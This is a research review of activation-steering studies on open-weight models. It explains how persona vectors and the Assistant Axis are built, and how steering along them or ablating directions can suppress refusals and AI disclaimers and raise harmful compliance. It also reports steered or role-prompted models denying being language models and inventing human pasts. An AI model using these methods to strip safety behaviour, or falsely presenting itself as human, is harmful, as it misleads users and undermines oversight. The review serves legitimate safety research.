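# Persistence of an AI assistant's trained identity and safety behaviour under activation steering

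## Background: the trained assistant, activation steering and what counts as persistence

Activation steering changes a large language model's behaviour by editing the numbers it computes as it runs, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. AI safety researchers use it, among other things, to test how well a model's trained character persists. They check whether a chatbot still calls itself an AI, prefers the same tasks and refuses harmful requests during steering. The results bear on how far people can rely on safety training and how literally they should take models' statements about themselves. Steering requires direct access to a model's internals, so most experiments use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of these models are much smaller and less capable than the leading commercial systems.

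### From text predictor to assistant

In pre-training, a language model learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Predicting a novel or a forum thread well requires some model of the people in it, so the resulting base model can continue a text in the voice of many characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call these characters personas in *The Persona Selection Model*.

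Next, in post-training, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its parameters until the assistant's replies come out the way they want. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods as fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback and training against a written specification of good behaviour. According to Marks and colleagues, the model remains a predictor of text throughout, but with no other instruction it now predicts the words of one particular persona, the default assistant.

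There is decent evidence that components of this persona exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues identified the main dimensions along which role-played characters differ inside Gemma 2 27B, then ran the same texts through the base model and found nearly identical dimensions. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for traits such as "evil" and "sycophantic" from OLMo-3-7B after only 0.22% of its pre-training, and those directions still steered the finished assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that later fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters also passed some of the characters' traits on to the assistant.

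"Selection" may be too simple a word, though. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view on which post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers. The assistant also seems to have some abilities that the base model lacks. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), post-trained models can recognise when they are producing their own text, while base models cannot. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they note that the evidence may be biased, because concepts carried over from pre-training may be the easiest for current tools to interpret. A weaker claim is enough to motivate steering experiments, namely that other characters remain available inside the model after post-training, so steering its activations might bring them out.

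The trained character has several parts that need to be measured separately. One is self-description, or what the model says about its own nature. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, measured one aspect of this, the "I'm just an AI" disclaimer, in eight pairs of base and post-trained models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On questions that invite self-reference, the base models disclaimed in 12% of answers and the post-trained models in 53%. The post-trained rate dropped to 36% when Maczan left out the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's turn from the assistant's. About two-fifths of the apparent effect of post-training therefore depends on the prompt format, so a steering comparison has to keep that format fixed.

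In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) measured models' preferences by what they chose rather than what they said they preferred. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time, recorded which one the model completed, and fitted a score to each of 6,000 tasks to best account for the choices. "Preference" here means a stable pattern in what a model picks, whether or not the model feels anything.

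Refusal means declining harmful requests, and its rate varies considerably between models even without steering. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 97.4% of 313 forbidden prompts, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 69.0%. Refusal need not change along with self-description or preference. A model could stop calling itself an AI and still refuse harmful requests, or it could start complying with them while still calling itself an AI.

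### The residual stream and two ways to change it

Language models of this kind keep a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token: 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write the update, leaving out a normalisation step, as

h′ = h + Attention(h), then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

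where the attention part brings in information from other tokens and the MLP, a small neural network, works on each token separately. The running vector h is the residual stream. Because layers only ever add to it, an edit at one layer carries forward to all the layers above. The same arithmetic leaves later layers free to write back what an edit took out.

Two edits account for most of the experiments. Addition pushes the stream along a chosen steering vector v, with a coefficient α that sets the strength:

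h ← h + αv

Directional ablation removes whatever part of the stream lies along a direction r, where r has length 1:

h ← h − (h·r)r

Suppose the stream had two dimensions instead of thousands, with h = (2, 1) at some token and r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The dot product h·r = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 measures how much of h lies along r. Adding r with α = 3 gives (2, 1) + (1.8, 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4), which raises the amount along r from 2 to 5. Ablation subtracts 2r = (1.2, 1.6) from h, leaving (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Neither edit changes the part of h at right angles to r.

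Addition with α = −2 would have given the same result as ablation here, but only because the amount along r happened to be 2. Addition shifts every token by the same amount, while ablation removes however much each token has along r. At a token where h = (1, 3), the amount along r is 3, so α = −2 leaves 1 and ablation leaves 0. Where h = (2, −1), the amount is 0.4, so α = −2 overshoots to −1.6 and ablation again leaves 0.

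α means little by itself because activations are much larger in some models than in others. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, needed a coefficient of 2,000 on Gemma 2 27B but only 200 on Qwen 3 32B for the same kind of unit-length vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoid this problem by stating steering strength as a fraction of the average activation length at the steered layer.

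### Where steering vectors come from

The standard recipe is a difference of means. Collect activations from cases that show a trait and from cases that do not, average each set, and subtract:

v = mean of h (with the trait) − mean of h (without it)

If the averages were (2.6, 2.8) and (2.0, 2.0), the vector would be (0.6, 0.8), the r of the example above. Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, so the vector's meaning depends on which sets are contrasted. Contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones gives the refusal direction, and contrasting the default assistant with the average of many role-played characters gives the Assistant Axis. The weakness is that any other difference between the sets, such as length or tone, also ends up in the vector.

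Chen and colleagues automated this recipe in 2025 and named the resulting vectors persona vectors. Many later papers reuse the procedure with small changes. It starts from a trait described in ordinary words. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a language model then writes a one-sentence description of the trait, five pairs of opposed instructions (one to show the trait, one to show its opposite) and a rubric for scoring answers. The experimenter puts questions to the model under both kinds of instruction; Izawa and colleagues describe combining 20 questions with the five pairs, for 200 samples. Models do not always follow the instructions, so the experimenter filters the answers. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses a second model as judge and keeps only answers that score at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. The experimenter averages the residual stream over the response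 tokens of each remaining answer, then averages the results within each group. The difference between the two group averages at each layer is the persona vector for that layer.

Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced the instructions with a description of a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do. Such differences in method matter when comparing results. For example, Zhong and Li read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so their vector for a trait may capture something different from a vector for the same trait averaged over whole responses.

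Steering directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction in the dictionary is called an SAE feature. The autoencoder learns the features during training, and researchers then work out what each one stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. To steer, they add a feature's direction to the stream, just as they would add a difference of means. Marks and colleagues cite work in which researchers made the assistant sycophantic or secretive by turning up features that respond to sycophantic or secretive people in ordinary text. They also report that SAEs trained on a base model usually transfer well to its post-trained version. SAE features tend to be narrower than persona vectors. For example, the persona vector for "evil" splits into features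 for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, among others.

### Survival, suppression, return and removal

When an experimenter steers against a trait, the result falls under one of four headings.

| Outcome | What happens | What a test has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Survives | The trait appears about as often as it does without steering | That the push was strong enough to change something |
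| Suppressed | The trait leaves the output, but the model still represents it | That the information is readable inside the model, or that a small repair restores the behaviour |
| Returns | The trait disappears and then comes back, with the steering on or after it stops | When the trait came back, and whether the steering was still on |
| Gone | The trait is absent and nothing recovers it | That probes, repairs and retraining all fail |

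Claims that a trait survives steering can rest on weak evidence. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) sorted 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gained no more than 10 points when they added its vector. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks as an agent were natural in both models. But a trait that already scores near the top of the scale has little room to rise, so the label does not show that the trait would withstand steering against it.

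Return, or reassertion, can happen within a single answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic. In 3.8% of cases, the model interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and went back to the question while the steering was still active.

It is hard to tell whether steering has suppressed a trained behaviour or removed it. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so any removal lasts only for that run. Permanent removal requires changing the weights, as in the weight ablation that *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) contrasts with suppression at run time. Even within a run, a behaviour's absence from the output is poor evidence that the model no longer represents it internally.

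*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation of how a model can hold information that does not appear in its output. At its last step, a model turns the hidden state h into a score for every possible next token, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If moving h along some direction raises every score by the same amount, the probabilities do not change, so information stored along that direction does not affect the text. Let ε be the largest departure from an equal rise. Under the theorem's assumptions, the information about a secret S that reaches the output is at most ε² times the variance of the signal that S leaves along the direction. The lower bound on the information held in h does not depend on ε, so the information in the output can fall to zero while the information in h stays large. The theorem does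 not establish how often this happens.

Experiments on unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget something, tested whether the material remained in the model's hidden states. The researchers trained a small decoder on the hidden states of each layer, using part of the supposedly forgotten material, and tested it on the rest. In one example, three unlearned versions of LLaMA2-7B answered a question about a news story with 2004, 2001 and 2000. The decoder at layer 28 produced the right year, 2005, for all three. The results also depended on the kind of probe. One unlearning method, RMU, appeared robust under simple linear probes but revealed much of the material once the probe could generate text. Unlearning changes weights, so it is only loosely comparable to steering, but in both cases a changed output does not show that the original information is gone from the model.

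Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied the question in a toy network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them, where they could trace every contribution. They trained it to stop reporting one feature, B. Resetting a single number, the bias on B's output, raised detection of B from 0.505 to 0.815 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another repair also strengthened the output, but the output was stronger when B was absent than when it was present, and the detection score was 0.159. A trait has therefore come back only if it appears where it should and nowhere else. A model that refuses harmless and harmful requests alike after a repair has not recovered its refusal behaviour in any useful sense.

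In the toy network, when B shared an axis with a second feature pointing the opposite way, removing that axis destroyed both. A trait that vanishes under ablation may therefore not have been the feature the ablation targeted. When Samanta and colleagues let the internal representation change during training, a linear probe's score for B fell from 0.867 to 0.511, close to chance, but more flexible predictors still detected traces of B, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a trait is absent.

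A model may also still have a trait when researchers fail to extract a vector for it. In practice, calling a trait "gone" means that nobody has yet found a way to recover it. When its instructions contained the word "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples that Zeng and colleagues needed, so they had no positive set to average. A vector taken from a fine-tuned variant of the model still brought out the trait in the original.

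### What a fair test needs

Any large enough disturbance changes what a model writes, so experimenters compare their vector with random ones of the same length. Gilg and colleagues found that a random vector of matched length had no effect on Gemma-3-27B's choices. Maczan's random vector had almost no effect in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but it cut disclaimers in Qwen 2.5 7B by 25 percentage points, whereas subtracting the disclaimer vector cut them by only 10. The drop in disclaimers in that model is therefore very weak evidence about what the disclaimer vector does.

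One random vector is a weak control. Kelkar and colleagues used ten when they tried to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Their chosen vectors had effects 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random vectors' average on Gemma 2 27B, but only 1.0 to 1.7 beyond it on Qwen 3 32B. Random controls matter most when researchers claim that something disappeared. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), random sets of features made a model's original answer disappear in 74–88% of cases in most domains, but almost never produced the answer the experimenters wanted.

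Steering can also break text, and broken text contains no disclaimers or refusals. Maczan tested different steering strengths and pooled the results over three models. Without steering, 54% of answers contained a disclaimer. Subtracting the disclaimer vector at α = 2 reduced this to 40%, with under 1% of the text broken. At α = 3 the rate was 5%, with 15% broken. At α = 6 there were no disclaimers, but all of the text was broken, and *adding* the vector at that strength also gave zero, so the result at α = 6 is not evidence that subtraction removed the behaviour.

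Standard benchmarks do not detect when steering makes a model's answers incoherent. Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B until their answers stopped making sense, yet scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than half a point for all but one trait. A separate label for degenerate text, like the one Zhong and Li use alongside "refusal" and "bypass", works better, provided that the rate without steering is also measured, because Qwen2.5-7B's unsteered answers received that label on 25.9% of the forbidden prompts.

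Studies also need a way to judge whether each answer shows the trait, and because there are thousands of answers, the judge is nearly always another language model. Maczan checked the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, against 87 hand-labelled answers and found perfect agreement on disclaimers, but disclaimers are easy to identify because their wording is so recognisable. Traits like "evil" require more interpretation. Zeng and colleagues compared their judge with a second model on three traits and got similar curves, but two models can share a mistake, and their judge, gpt-oss-20b, was also one of the two models under study. Izawa and colleagues and Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked their judges against human ratings, which is a stronger test than comparing two models.

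## Steering a model away from its default assistant

Steering a model away from its default assistant requires a direction that separates the assistant from the other characters the model can play. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues built such a direction, the Assistant Axis, for three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They steered the models along it and asked them who they were.

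### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues first drew up 275 roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4, some human (gamer, editor) and some not (oracle, ghost, hive). Each role had five system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model reads before the user's first message. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" Pairing every prompt with every question gave 5 × 240 = 1,200 responses per role. For the default assistant, they collected 1,200 responses to the same questions, some with no system prompt and the rest with prompts like "Respond as yourself".

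GPT-4.1-mini judged how fully each response took on its role. In full role-play the model never mentions being an AI, while in partial role-play it calls itself an AI but shows some features of the role. Lu and colleagues treated the two kinds separately, so a role like "robot" could produce two vectors, and they required at least ten responses for a role to count. Each role vector is the average of the residual stream at the model's middle layer over all response tokens. This gave 448 role vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.

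They then looked for the main differences among these vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a cloud of points is most spread out. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the role vectors and r̄ is their average, the first component (PC1) is the direction w of length 1 for which the numbers

(rᵢ − r̄)·w

vary the most. Each later component does the same at right angles to the ones before it. A few components went a long way: 4 in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama covered 70% of the variation among roles, in spaces with thousands of dimensions.

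PC1 was similar in all three models. It runs from fantastical characters (bard, ghost, leviathan) to roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant, and the roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between any two models. Later components were less similar across models. The second runs from collective beings (swarm, hive) to individuals (teenager, amateur) in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic roles in Gemma.

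Lu and colleagues computed these components from the role vectors alone, and only afterwards checked where the default assistant fell. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, it lay 0.03 from one end of PC1. On the next nine components it lay between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, where 0.50 is the exact middle. In other words, the assistant is extreme in one respect and unremarkable in the others. This suggested a simpler definition, a difference of means:

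Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default assistant − mean of the full role-play vectors

Cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1, is the usual measure of how well two directions agree. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Between the Assistant Axis and PC1, it was above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer in all three models. This is strong agreement, because unrelated directions in such large spaces are usually close to right angles. The two directions are still not identical, since the square of the cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, and 0.71² is only about one half. In a fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, PC1 did not clearly pick out the assistant, so Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means to anyone repeating the work.

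PC1 points in roughly the same direction as the Assistant Axis, even though the default assistant was not in its data. This is more informative than the existence of the axis itself, because a difference of means always separates the two groups used to compute it. The evidence is still not fully independent, because the role vectors include partial role-play, in which the model still called itself an AI, and this may have helped align PC1 with the assistant.

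### What replaces the assistant

For the main steering experiment, Lu and colleagues picked the 50 roles closest to the assistant end of the axis, among them researcher, lawyer and debugger. Unsteered models typically still identify as an AI when playing these roles, so the experiment could show whether steering removed that identification. The researchers wrote four system prompts per role and paired each with five questions, for 1,000 combinations. The questions were "Who are you?", "What is your name?", "Where did you come from?", "Are you a large language model?" and "Are you role-playing?" They steered the residual stream away from the assistant at a middle layer, at every token of the prompt and answer, with a strength set relative to the typical size of activations at that layer. DeepSeek-V3 then classified each answer as coming from the assistant, a human character, a nonhuman character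 or a mystical voice, with further labels for ambiguous and nonsensical text.

In these examples, Qwen's answers moved further from its default identity as steering increased. In the role of an economist, the unsteered model said it was a large language model from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab in China. With steering, it named São Paulo as its birthplace. With stronger steering, it answered "1993, and I am here to make sense of this world", and told the user to go out and find the answer. In the role of a debugger, the unsteered model gave its name as Qwen. With steering, it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it called itself "C-17", a coder who prays to "the god of the code".

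At these strengths, steering changed what the model said it was far more than whether it followed instructions or offered help. Alex Carter was still a debugger, the role given in the system prompt. As a secretary, steered Qwen called itself Evelyn Carter and asked, "How may I assist you this day?" As an accountant, it avoided saying whether it was a language model and compared itself to a calculator and a spreadsheet, but it still offered to look at the user's finances.

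The three models differed both in where they started and in what they turned into:

| Model | Without steering | Steered away from the assistant | Steered to the extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | Consistently an AI, often under its own name | Mostly human characters with names, birthplaces and careers | Still often human, but increasingly mystical |
| Gemma 2 27B | An AI with a job title, such as "Judge LawBot" | Mostly nonhuman characters, seldom human ones | Theatrical, mystical prose |
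| Llama 3.3 70B | Often a human character already, though it admits to role-playing when asked | The most likely of the three to leave the assistant, with human and nonhuman characters about equally common | Theatrical, mystical prose |

The unsteered baseline matters because Llama could present itself as human without any steering. A prompt to act as a planner was enough for it to introduce itself as Ethan Thompson. With steering, it no longer readily acknowledged being a large language model when asked directly. Asked in the role of an engineer whether it was one, unsteered Llama answered that it was, and also an engineer, while steered Llama answered, "No, I am not a large language model."

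The mystical voice that appears under extreme steering may come partly from how Lu and colleagues built the axis. Steering away from the assistant also steers the model towards the average of all the role-played characters, which include ghosts, bards and leviathans. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, suggests in its summary of the study that the style reflects behaviour shared at the extreme of "average role-playing". The exact direction also matters, since Qwen invented human lives more often and spoke mystically less often when Lu and colleagues steered it along PC1 instead. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the mystical character as a hidden self that post-training covered up.

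The experiment is a limited test of self-description. Every prompt assigned a role, so the results show that steering makes a model more willing to become what a prompt asks for, but not what the model would call itself under steering alone. Lu and colleagues also did not compare the axis with random vectors of the same length. Steering towards the assistant did make models more resistant to role-play prompts, which partly makes up for the missing comparison, because a generic disturbance would be unlikely to have opposite effects in opposite directions. The label "nonhuman" is another weakness, because the judge's instructions also apply it to answers that stay in the role, never mention being an AI and do not clearly pretend to be human. Some answers with that label may therefore involve little change of identity. The researchers checked their judge of harmful answers against a human evaluator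 but report no such check for this judge.

### The same axis before post-training

Lu and colleagues tested whether post-training creates the assistant from nothing. If it does, a direction taken from the post-trained model should have little meaningful effect on the base model. They took the Assistant Axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models, which are openly available.

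The researchers gave each base model five sentence openings to complete, three about purpose ("My job is to", "My purpose is to", "I exist to") and two about character ("I would describe myself as", "People would say I am"). They generated 400 completions per opening at each steering strength and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort them into categories.

Steering towards the assistant made both base models describe helpful human occupations, such as therapist and consultant, more often and religious or spiritual purposes much less often. Both described themselves in more agreeable terms, such as friendly, kind and helpful. Gemma also described itself as less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama described itself as less creative and curious. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mostly inherits helpful and harmless human characters from pre-training and acquires other associations, such as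 being an AI, during post-training.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half is weaker because none of the ten categories for purpose covers software or AI. If the base model had described itself as a computer program, that completion would have gone under "other". Such cases were probably rare, since the researchers chose the categories after summarising the completions, but an opening like "My job is to" already favours a human occupation. AI self-description also sometimes appears before post-training, as the disclaimers from Maczan's base models showed.

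Lu and colleagues found closely matching dimensions in Gemma's base and post-trained models, which also suggests that the post-trained model inherited them. The first three had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 across the two models. Individual role vectors had similarities above 0.99, but raw averages of activations tend to share a large common part whatever the character, so the figures for the dimensions are more informative. They show that the base model distinguishes between these characters when it reads their words, but not that it would have written those words itself.

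Individual traits follow a similar pattern. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the finished OLMo-3-7B assistant with vectors from early in pre-training. These had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pre-training. Post-training mostly changed how strongly the vectors affected the model. Steering towards "evil" and "sycophantic" became less effective mainly after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

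Post-training does seem to add a preference for harmless tasks, though. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) tests models on a message in which a user says a coin flip will decide between a harmless request and a harmful one. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model predicts the next word. Base models gave heads and tails nearly equal probabilities, as a neutral predictor should. Many post-trained models gave a higher probability to whichever side led to the harmless task. On average, Qwen 2.5 14B gave that side a probability of about 83% and Gemma 3 27B about 79%, but Llama 3.1 8B only about 54%.

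This is hard to explain if the model plays the assistant only during the assistant's turn, because here it is predicting the user's words. It is unlikely that post-training simply taught the models what users tend to ask for, since safety training contains many harmful requests, which should push the prediction the other way. Nguyen also found that the bias tended to be larger for pairs of tasks where the assistant more strongly preferred the harmless one when asked directly.

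In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias appeared at the DPO stage. It did not appear in OLMo 3 32B Think, a reasoning model that went through the same stages but with DPO data that compared the quality of reasoning instead of the assistant's conduct. Together with the results on trait vectors, this suggests that pre-training supplies the directions along which characters differ, including something close to the Assistant Axis. Post-training then seems to set the model's default position along those directions, attach the AI identity more firmly and, in some models, spread the assistant's preferences beyond its own turns. Nguyen leaves open whether that spread comes from the character or from a change in the underlying predictor.

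### The assistant in other languages

Lu and colleagues worked only in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) uses the same method to compute a separate Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B, the Qwen model that Lu and colleagues used. Yoo and colleagues translated a sample of 30 roles and 50 questions with GPT-5.6 Sol. The smaller sample made little difference to the English axis, which had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the one Lu and colleagues published.

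Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. It fell with the amount of text available in a language, which Yoo and colleagues estimated from the language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web:

| Languages | Share of web pages | Mean similarity to the English axis |
|---|---|---|
| 11 high-resource (e.g. Spanish, Russian, Japanese) | above 1% | 0.846 |
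| 10 medium-resource (e.g. Arabic, Korean, Hindi) | 0.1–1% | 0.777 |
| 9 low-resource (e.g. Tamil, Burmese, Swahili) | below 0.1% | 0.577 |

Sampling noise cannot account for differences this large. The axes from two independent English runs had a similarity of 0.969, and those from two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. If the true axes in the two languages were identical, noise of that size would lower the measured similarity only to about 0.93 (√(0.969 × 0.886)), far above the observed 0.378. The pattern also held when Yoo and colleagues used all responses, unfiltered by the judge, and when they controlled for each language's distance from English. Tokenization explained part of the pattern, because the model splits text in rarer languages into more and shorter tokens, and this was independently associated with lower similarity. Nobody checked the translations by hand, so poorer translations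 into rarer languages may also have contributed.

The axes still have much in common. Yoo and colleagues used a method that links directions inside the model to the words they make likely in its output. In 26 of the 31 languages, the word that best matched the axis was "recommendations" or "policies". Chinese was the main exception to the resource pattern. It is among the best-represented languages, but its axis had a similarity of only 0.621 to the English one. The Chinese axis was also the longest, meaning that the default assistant and the role-played characters were furthest apart in that language. The researchers suggest that the Chinese assistant may be defined partly by following rules, including rules on politically sensitive topics, but they did not test this.

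In low-resource languages the axis was shorter, and the default assistant lay nearer the role-playing end of the English axis. This may mean that the model distinguishes less sharply between being the assistant and playing someone else in those languages. It probably does not mean that the model slips into other characters more easily, because it fully took on the assigned role in only 38% of responses in low-resource languages, compared with 82% in high-resource ones. The choice of axis had a small but measurable effect on behaviour. Across nine languages, steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis raised harmful compliance by 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English axis did.

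Yoo and colleagues found the same relation with resources in Gemma 2 27B and a weaker one in Llama 3.3 70B, but they ran the steering tests only on Qwen. At least in these models, no single region of activation space represents "the assistant" equally well in every language.

### How loose is the tether?

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models towards the assistant's region but "only loosely tethers them to it". Their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML keeps this wording. Anthropic limits the claim to "the models we studied here", and the evidence fits this narrower version better.

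Steering alone cannot show that a model is only loosely tethered to its default assistant, because a strong enough push will displace any behaviour. The push has to be compared with what happens in ordinary use. Cases without steering provide better evidence of a loose tether. Long emotional or philosophical conversations move models away from the assistant along the axis, and a role prompt alone made Llama introduce itself as Ethan Thompson, a human planner. However, developers also train assistants to play roles on request, so Llama may still have been acting as the assistant when it did this. Ordinary requests for explanations can also bring a displaced assistant back, so there is some pull towards the default.

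The choice of models limits the conclusion further. All three are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and none was at the frontier. None reasoned before answering, because the researchers switched off Qwen's thinking mode. These experiments therefore cannot show whether a model that reasons first would notice that "born in São Paulo" cannot be true of it, or would reason in character and make the story more convincing. Size could also matter. Nguyen found that the bias towards harmless tasks generally grew with size within each model family, up to 72 billion parameters, and that fine-tuning on harmful advice weakened it least in the largest model tested that way. This is a reason to expect some parts of the trained character to hold more firmly in larger models, though Nguyen's finding concerns a preference, not self-description.

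Lu and colleagues think it is probably wrong to assume that a single straight line can represent the assistant, and that the weights may encode parts of it that never show up clearly in the activations. Two other papers support this doubt. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) reports that, in three families of chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, information about a persona was spread over roughly ten directions. Plain cosine similarity did not detect this information, which is a reason for caution in interpreting the low figures between languages. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found separate SAE features in Gemma-3-4B for separate aspects of the assistant. Some made the assistant step in and comment on the role it had been playing. Others gave a role-played character the assistant's habits,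 such as repeatedly offering help, while the character kept its own identity.

If the assistant's character has several parts, steering along one direction can change one part and leave others in place. Steered Qwen's answers fit this pattern, since they give a false name and birthplace and then offer to help. The Assistant Axis experiments are therefore good evidence that steering easily changes how these three models describe themselves when a prompt supplies an alternative, but much weaker evidence that it easily changes the whole trained character.

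## What remains of the assistant inside other personas

A model that stops presenting itself as an assistant may have lost very little of its assistant identity. It can drop the "I'm just an AI" disclaimer and still describe itself as software. It can play a doctor without mentioning that it is an AI, then disclose this if the prompt allows it. Even while it speaks as a janitor or a dog, some internal features that researchers associate with the assistant may stay active. The evidence about internal features comes from open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

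### Disclaimers and claims of feeling

In the eight small post-trained models that Maczan studied, the chat template increased disclaimers and reduced claims of feeling, such as "I feel" or "I find joy in". On questions that invite self-reference, these claims fell from 15% to 1% of answers. Both changes occurred in every model. Without the template, the post-trained models claimed feelings more often than the base models they came from, which did so in 5.5% of answers. One likely reason is that post-training makes models talk about themselves more. On a scale from 0 to 2, the judge scored self-reference at 0.72 for base models, 1.27 for post-trained models without the template and 1.90 with it.

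Maczan then computed a difference-of-means vector for disclaimers in three of the models, and added or subtracted it at every token the model generated. These are the resulting disclaimer rates:

| Model | No template | No template, vector added | Template | Template, vector added | Template, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 70% | 25% |
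| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 65% |

Adding the vector without the template brought disclaimers back to at least the level the template produces, so for this one behaviour a fixed vector has much the same effect as a formatting choice. Maczan did not trace how the template changes the activations, so the two may work through different mechanisms.

The evidence is weaker for subtraction than for addition. The prompt set had only ten self-reference questions, so the whole ten-point drop in Qwen or Gemma could come from one question that went from always drawing a disclaimer to never drawing one. In Qwen, as noted earlier, a random vector also cut disclaimers more than subtracting the real one did, and Maczan has no explanation for this. The 30-point rise from adding the vector to Qwen is harder to dismiss, because the random vector lowered the rate.

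Maczan found that the steering vectors for disclaimers and claims of feeling point weakly in the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.17 and 0.44. If the two behaviours were opposite ends of one scale, the similarity would be near −1. Subtracting the disclaimer vector also left claims of feeling mostly unchanged. Adding a separate vector for claims of feeling increased them in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen, which made such claims too rarely to give a clean vector.

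A model can therefore stop giving disclaimers and still identify as an AI. Maczan's judge counted an answer as a disclaimer if it denied or limited the model's inner experience or abilities. A plain technical account of how the model generates text is not a disclaimer by this definition, but the model still describes itself as a machine. A model can also claim feelings without giving up that identity. Without the template, Gemma described "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me" and added that people call it AI. Steered Qwen, by contrast, claimed a human past when it said it was born in São Paulo. Showing a change of identity requires claims like this one, not just a lower disclaimer rate.

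### Experts who leave out that they are AI

A model that doesn't mention it is an AI goes further than one that drops a disclaimer, but not as far as one that claims a human past. Role prompts often have this effect without any steering. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) tested 16 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. Diep asked each model four questions about its expertise, starting with how it had acquired its knowledge. None asked directly whether it was an AI.

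With no role, or with a prompt that called them AI assistants, the models acknowledged being AI in more than 99% of answers. With a professional role, the average fell to 36.2%:

| Role | Answers that acknowledge being an AI |
|---|---|
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small-business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

Some models went further and described medical school and surgical training they had never had. The differences between roles may come from the prompts as much as from the professions. The neurosurgeon prompt described a renowned surgeon with 25 years of experience, while the only credential in the financial adviser prompt was having hundreds of clients.

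A second experiment tested whether the models could still acknowledge being AI without giving up the neurosurgeon role. When Diep added the sentence "If asted about your true nature, answer honestly", the rate of acknowledgement rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. In many cases, then, the models could still say they were AI, but the role had stopped them from doing so. The results do not show that the models were trying to deceive anyone, because the original prompt told them they were experienced surgeons, and a model that did not mention being AI may have been following that instruction.

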